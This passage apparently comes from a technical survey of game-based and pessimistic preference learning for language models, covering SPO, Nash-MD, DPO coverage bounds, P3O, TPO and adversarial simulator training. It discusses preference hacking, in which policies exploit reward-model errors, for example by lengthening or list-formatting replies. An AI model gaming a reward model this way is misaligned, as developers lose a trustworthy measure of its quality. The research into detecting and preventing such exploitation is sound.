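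Theorists are still working on the training process. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical overview, describes optimisation in these games as more delicate than in ordinary RLHF, requiring cautious updates. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that standard iterative methods can explore too little. These methods' guarantees can worsen exponentially as the penalty for leaving the starting model weakens. The paper proposes adding deliberate exploration, the subject of Dann's doctoral thesis. Other researchers have changed the game, for example by adding players in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) or letting one player move first in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

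### Objections

Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that training a chatbot with SPO requires at least two answers to each prompt, because answers to different prompts are not comparable, while a reward model can score a single answer. In the robot tests, SPO could instead compare each new trajectory with old ones in the queue. This limitation may not be severe, since Tsai and colleagues found no clear benefit from seven samples per prompt over one, although they always added a teacher's answer for comparison. Wu and colleagues got similar results when they estimated win rates from two answers instead of five, but they still generated all five and picked the best and the worst, so their test doesn't show that generating two is enough.

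The gap between theory and practice is more serious. The theorems for SPO and SPPO cover the average of all the policies from training, but developers normally deploy a single policy. The practical version of SPO returns whichever policy does best on validation data, and Tsai and colleagues never evaluated the average policy either. The difference can be large when preferences form a cycle. A learner might answer mostly a for a while, then mostly c, then mostly b. The average could be excellent even though each of the three policies is easy to beat. The Ant's circle also came from the whole training run, so it doesn't show that any one policy covered all directions.

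One could average the policies by storing all of them and picking one at random for each prompt, but this would take a great deal of memory. Nash-MD avoids this because its *last* policy provably approaches the equilibrium. After T steps, the remaining distance is at most 8 / (β²(T + 1)), where β is the weight of the penalty. The proof applies only to policies that store a separate probability for every answer, which no language model does. The equilibrium also includes the penalty, so it is not quite the minimax winner. Halving β brings it closer but makes the bound four times as large.

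It is also debatable whether a chatbot should choose its answers at random. Munos and colleagues argue for it with an example of three groups of nearly equal size whose preferences form a cycle. The policy that maximises a reward model's score always gives the same answer, and a tiny change in the groups' sizes makes it switch completely to another. The equilibrium gives each answer about a third of the time and shifts only slightly when the sizes change. Choosing at random seems fair for the style of a poem but is harder to defend for medical advice, where a patient who gets the worse answer gains nothing from someone else getting a better one. In the example above, the minimax winner gives answer b a fifth of the time, although people prefer a to b by four to one.

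This danger is limited, because an answer that beats every alternative gets all the probability. But for the same reason, minimax winners do less for minorities than the paper implies. Swamy and colleagues give the example of two options, each preferred by half of the raters, where a reward model may pick one almost every time and leave half the raters dissatisfied. But with an exact tie, every policy is a minimax winner, including one that always picks the same option. If the split is 51 to 49, the only minimax winner always picks the majority's choice. Randomising helps to resolve cycles, but it doesn't generally give groups their preferred answers in proportion to their size.

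A lot depends on how common cycles are. Psychologists have observed inconsistent choices since the 1960s, and Swamy and colleagues also cite the high rate of disagreement among people who rate chatbot answers. But disagreement alone doesn't create a cycle, and a reward model can represent a 60–40 split. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Liu and colleagues that cycles are very likely under one mathematical model of preferences. None of this establishes how often cycles occur in the comparisons developers collect, or how much damage they do there.

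Another weakness of reward models, even if cycles are rare, is that their scores depend on which answers people happened to compare. In the three-answer example, ten times as many comparisons between c and a would make the reward model rank c first, even though nobody's preferences had changed. The minimax winner would stay the same because it depends only on the preferences. Munos and colleagues make this argument for preference models in general, but add that a model trained on limited data will still depend somewhat on what the data contain.

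## Later work on flawed preference data and reward models

The experiments with SPO used a program that could compare any two outputs on request. Developers who rely on human judgments usually have a fixed set of comparisons, and a model fitted to that set can be badly wrong about other outputs. Between 2024 and 2026, Dann and several groups of co-authors studied what a training method can still achieve when the data have gaps, the reward model is poor or the aims conflict.

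### Coverage

*Offline* preference learning uses only a fixed dataset, as DPO does. To see how it can go wrong, suppose a prompt has three possible answers, a, b and c, and c is gibberish. The dataset compares only a with b, and people chose a 90% of the time. DPO's training loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two compared answers. If the starting model treats a and b equally and β is 1, the best ratio is 9 to 1. Both of these policies achieve it:

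| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible policy | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| Broken policy | 9% | 1% | 90% |

The loss is the same for both policies, so the data does not steer training away from the one that writes gibberish nine times out of ten.

Coverage measures this risk. In its simplest form it is the largest ratio, over all answers y, between an answer's probability under the policy one hopes to learn and its probability in the data:

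C = max π\*(y) / D(y).

If the sensible policy is the target and c makes up 1% of the sampled answers, C is 10. If c never appears, C is infinite. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov use a weaker condition in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (2025). It requires a policy's average squared error on the target's answers to be at most C times its error on the data. This can hold even when an answer is missing from the data, if the model generalises correctly from similar answers.

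They proved that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and the learned policy is at most

√(ε/m) + √(Cε/m) + ½ e^R · Cε/m,

where ε is the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum, m is the curvature of the loss and R limits how far apart the log-probabilities of two answers can be. The proof assumes that the model is able to represent the target. For DPO, the target is the exact solution of the standard RLHF problem if the Bradley–Terry model holds. It is generally not the minimax winner, which the SPO paper had shown to be out of reach for methods of this kind.

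The choice of loss function matters through its effect on the curvature m. DPO's logistic loss flattens out as the ratio between two answers grows. If every rater preferred a to b, the loss would keep falling as the ratio went to infinity. IPO, a rival method, uses a squared loss, which has constant curvature and a finite target for the ratio.

Agarwal and colleagues tested both losses on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries, using a T5 language model with 770 million parameters. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared the trained models' summaries with the starting model's. With the logistic loss, quality peaked after about 2,000 of the 20,000 training steps and then collapsed, while with the squared loss it rose about as quickly and stayed high. The logistic loss also sharply reduced the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected summaries in the dataset. The lost probability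 must have gone to other texts, as in the gibberish example.

They also tried removing the normalising baseline, so that the method no longer divided each answer's probability by the starting model's. In theory this changes the target, which no longer includes the starting model's information about good text. Removing the baseline made the summaries slightly but consistently worse with the squared loss. With the logistic loss, it made no clear difference until the versions with and without the baseline had both collapsed.

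The measured R was about 73 for the logistic loss and below 5 for the squared loss. Since e⁷³ is roughly 5 × 10³¹, the bound is too loose to be useful for DPO. It doesn't prove that DPO must fail, so the evidence against the logistic loss comes mostly from the experiment, which tested one fairly small model on one task.

### Preference hacking and pessimism

*Preference hacking* is reward hacking in a broader sense, in which a policy exploits errors in a learned preference model or reward model. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model takes no account of where the learned model is reliable. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, a paper that Dann and Agarwal co-wrote, use the uncertainty itself. The basic version works as follows:

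1. Fit a preference model to the data.
2. Keep every preference function that fits the data almost as well.
3. For each policy, find the opponent and the preference function in this set that together give it the lowest win rate.
4. Choose the policy whose lowest win rate is highest.

This reverses the optimism of Dann's doctoral work, because training on fixed data provides no way to test whether an option that looks promising is good.

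The basic version has a flaw. Suppose that a always beats b, and that the data contain no comparisons with c. A policy that always answers a has a worst-case win rate of zero, because the opponent can answer c, and c might beat everything. The only protection is to answer c sometimes too, so the pessimistic policy answers a half the time and c half the time, which guarantees it a win rate of 25%. If c is gibberish, a policy that always answers a beats this one 75% of the time. Pessimism about rewards doesn't have this problem, because it gives unfamiliar answers a low score.

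Gupta and colleagues fix the flaw by restricting the opponent to policies that the data cover well. In the example it can then use only a and b, and the best response is always a. They proved that the resulting policy's true win rate against any covered policy is at least

½ − 2√(Cε),

where C is again a measure of coverage and ε limits how much the plausible preference functions disagree about pairs in the data. The guarantee is demanding. With C = 4, the average disagreement must be no more than 0.0001 to ensure a win rate of 46%. It also promises nothing against a better answer that the data do not cover.

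Their practical algorithm, P3O, trains the policy and the preference model against each other. The policy learns to beat a moving average of its past versions, while the preference model shifts its predictions against the policy, with a penalty for departing from what it learned from the data. A variant called PRPO does the same with a reward model. The proof doesn't apply to P3O, because P3O maximises an upper bound on the intended objective, and a high upper bound does not ensure a high true value.

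The tests used TL;DR and a set of conversations in which an assistant has to give a helpful reply. The policies were the same size of T5 model for summaries and an 8-billion-parameter model based on Google's PaLM for conversations. The baselines were DPO, REINFORCE (ordinary RL on a reward model) and Nash-EMA, a version of the game-based method of Munos and colleagues. Gemini 1.5 Flash compared the best version of each policy from training, and P3O won the following shares:

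| P3O against | Summaries | Helpful replies |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65% | 69% |
| REINFORCE | 63% | 54% |
| Nash-EMA | 66% | 33% |
| PRPO | 53% | 59% |

P3O and PRPO also kept their quality with further training, while DPO got worse. On the conversation task, REINFORCE eventually formatted nearly every reply as a list, and its replies and Nash-EMA's were 40–50% longer than those of the pessimistic methods. Gupta and colleagues attribute Nash-EMA's win on this task partly to the judge's preference for long replies, and P3O did much better against Nash-EMA when they instructed the judge to value conciseness too. Their explanation is plausible, but it also means that the ranking depends on the judge's instructions. PRPO lost narrowly to REINFORCE on this task, with a 46% win rate.

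The summaries are a better argument against relying on distance from the starting model. REINFORCE inflated its summaries and P3O did not, even though REINFORCE stayed closer to that model.

These experiments support pessimism in general more than the restriction on the opponent, which is the paper's main theoretical idea. In both language tasks, Gupta and colleagues set the parameter that brings the data into the opponent's policy to zero, because the starting model already resembled the source of the data. They tested the restriction only on problems with three possible answers. It worked well when the rarely sampled answer was bad, but methods without pessimism could do better when that answer was good.

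Other researchers have since found benefits from pessimism using other methods. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a pessimistic reward model made the distance penalty unnecessary, and the policy performed well far from its starting point. Ahmed, Wang and Wang developed a pessimistic form of DPO for sparse and noisy comparisons, which needs only some extra fine-tuning of an ordinary DPO model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-N sampling, where a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, though its proofs cover a simplified setting.

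### Reusing imperfect reward models

Sometimes developers can still collect human comparisons, but each one is expensive. They may also have reward models that are partly right, such as one trained for another language, a large chatbot acting as judge, or a formula that measures overlap with an expert's summary. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, looked for a way to benefit from these without knowing in advance which are good. (Bingcong Li, the second author, is not the Lihong Li of the certificates paper.)

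Their starting point is a link between quality and coverage. In ordinary RL, a nearly optimal policy can be useless for finding the best one. If two drugs are almost equally good, a clinic that always prescribes the slightly worse one loses little but learns nothing about the other. The RLHF penalty changes this, because the best policy then keeps some probability on everything the starting model might write. Huang and colleagues proved that

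coverage coefficient ≤ 1 + κ × (optimality gap) / β,

where the coefficient measures how well a policy covers the best one (1 is perfect), the gap includes the penalty, and κ is roughly e^(2R/β) for rewards between 0 and R. A policy that scores well is therefore also a good source of data.

Their algorithm, TPO, spends part of its time on ordinary online learning and the rest collecting comparisons with whichever candidate policy looks best. One candidate is trained offline on all the comparisons collected so far, and TPO estimates its value pessimistically. The others are each optimised for one of the existing reward models, and TPO estimates their values optimistically so that it tries each of them. If one of the reward models is good, TPO's regret is small early on. In the long run, its regret grows in proportion to √T, without the factor for the complexity of the policy class that appears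 in earlier bounds. The offline training on its own data, called "self-transfer", works even with no outside reward models.

The theorem requires human choices to follow the Bradley–Terry model, so it excludes the cyclic preferences that motivated SPO. The constants can also be enormous. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, κ is about 485 million, and the formula guarantees a coefficient of 2 only once the gap is below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which could take a very long time to reach.

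TPO is too slow for language models, so Huang and colleagues tested a simpler method that picks whichever candidate wins most often against the current policy. The theory supports this only in part, because a low win rate is a sign of poor coverage but a high one doesn't prove good coverage. They trained a T5 model with 80 million parameters to summarise articles from XSum, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. After three rounds, the new method won 54.0% of comparisons with repeated DPO, 53.3% with a version that used only the worst source, and 50.6% with one that used only the best.

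The method thus did about as well as if the developers had known the best source from the start. But it did only slightly better than using no source, and no people judged the summaries.

### One model for several rewards

Reward models can also conflict because they measure different things, such as how brief a summary is and how much it includes. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) describes the usual approach, which is to train the model on a weighted average of the objectives. A developer who wants a different balance has to train again.

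*Conditional Language Policy* (CLP), a 2024 paper by Kaiwen Wang, Dann and 18 others, made the weights an input to the model instead. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), CLP feeds them into the attention layers, the parts of the model that relate words to one another. A user can ask the same model for 80% brevity and 20% detail, and later reverse the two. Earlier methods described the desired balance in the prompt.

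CLP is now one of many such methods. A 2025 successor, HoE, combines small add-on modules that specialise in different preferences. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning* adapts this kind of conditioning to let users set how much risk a model takes. Two more papers from 2026, *One Model for All* and *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, cite CLP and share its goal of a single adjustable model.

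Adjustable weights let users settle a conflict for themselves, whereas SPO searches for one policy to serve everyone. But the weights do not make the individual reward models more accurate, so a policy can still exploit their errors.

### Training a simulator as a game

In their May 2026 paper on simulators, Dann and colleagues return to a more general version of this problem. Suppose the clinic trains its prescribing policy in a simulator that is right about 99% of cases but exaggerates the benefit of one rare dose. RL will train the policy to prescribe that dose to everyone. Lowering the simulator's average error may not help, because training still favors any action whose benefit the simulator exaggerates.

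They therefore train the simulator against an opponent. The opponent looks for the policy whose value the simulator gets most wrong, and the simulator tries to make that worst error as small as possible:

min over simulators, max over policies: |V(real) − V(simulated)|.

Searching all policies directly for the one whose value the simulator gets most wrong is hard. The paper's main theorem replaces this search with an ordinary RL problem in the real environment, where the reward for each step is the simulator's error in predicting the next state. The worst error in value is at most a constant times the highest total prediction error that any policy can collect. The algorithm runs a policy that seeks out these prediction errors, retrains the simulator on the data collected, and repeats.

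Dann and colleagues call this result a duality, but as stated it gives only an upper bound. The difference can matter. They point out that a good simulator may ignore a background television showing static, since the static doesn't affect rewards. The error-seeking policy, however, would earn reward for watching it.

In the experiments, a computer program stood in for the real world. In the first, a simple navigation problem, an agent had to pass through a windy gap in a wall, and the initial data covered the gap poorly. The algorithm concentrated its sampling around the gap and learned how the wind behaved there. Across five simulated control tasks, prediction errors in the most sensitive regions were lower than the baseline's by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2. The baseline had only the original, deliberately biased data, so part of this gain may come from collecting better data. In a second, fairer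 comparison, both methods had a million steps in the real environment. Policies trained only in the new simulators came close to the best possible performance on all four tasks, while the baseline's policies failed on three.

Dann and colleagues argue that the same game, with a reward model in place of the simulator, could make reward models harder to hack. They did not test this on a language model. A fixed dataset like P3O's would also not be enough, because someone would have to judge the answers that the error-seeking policy finds.
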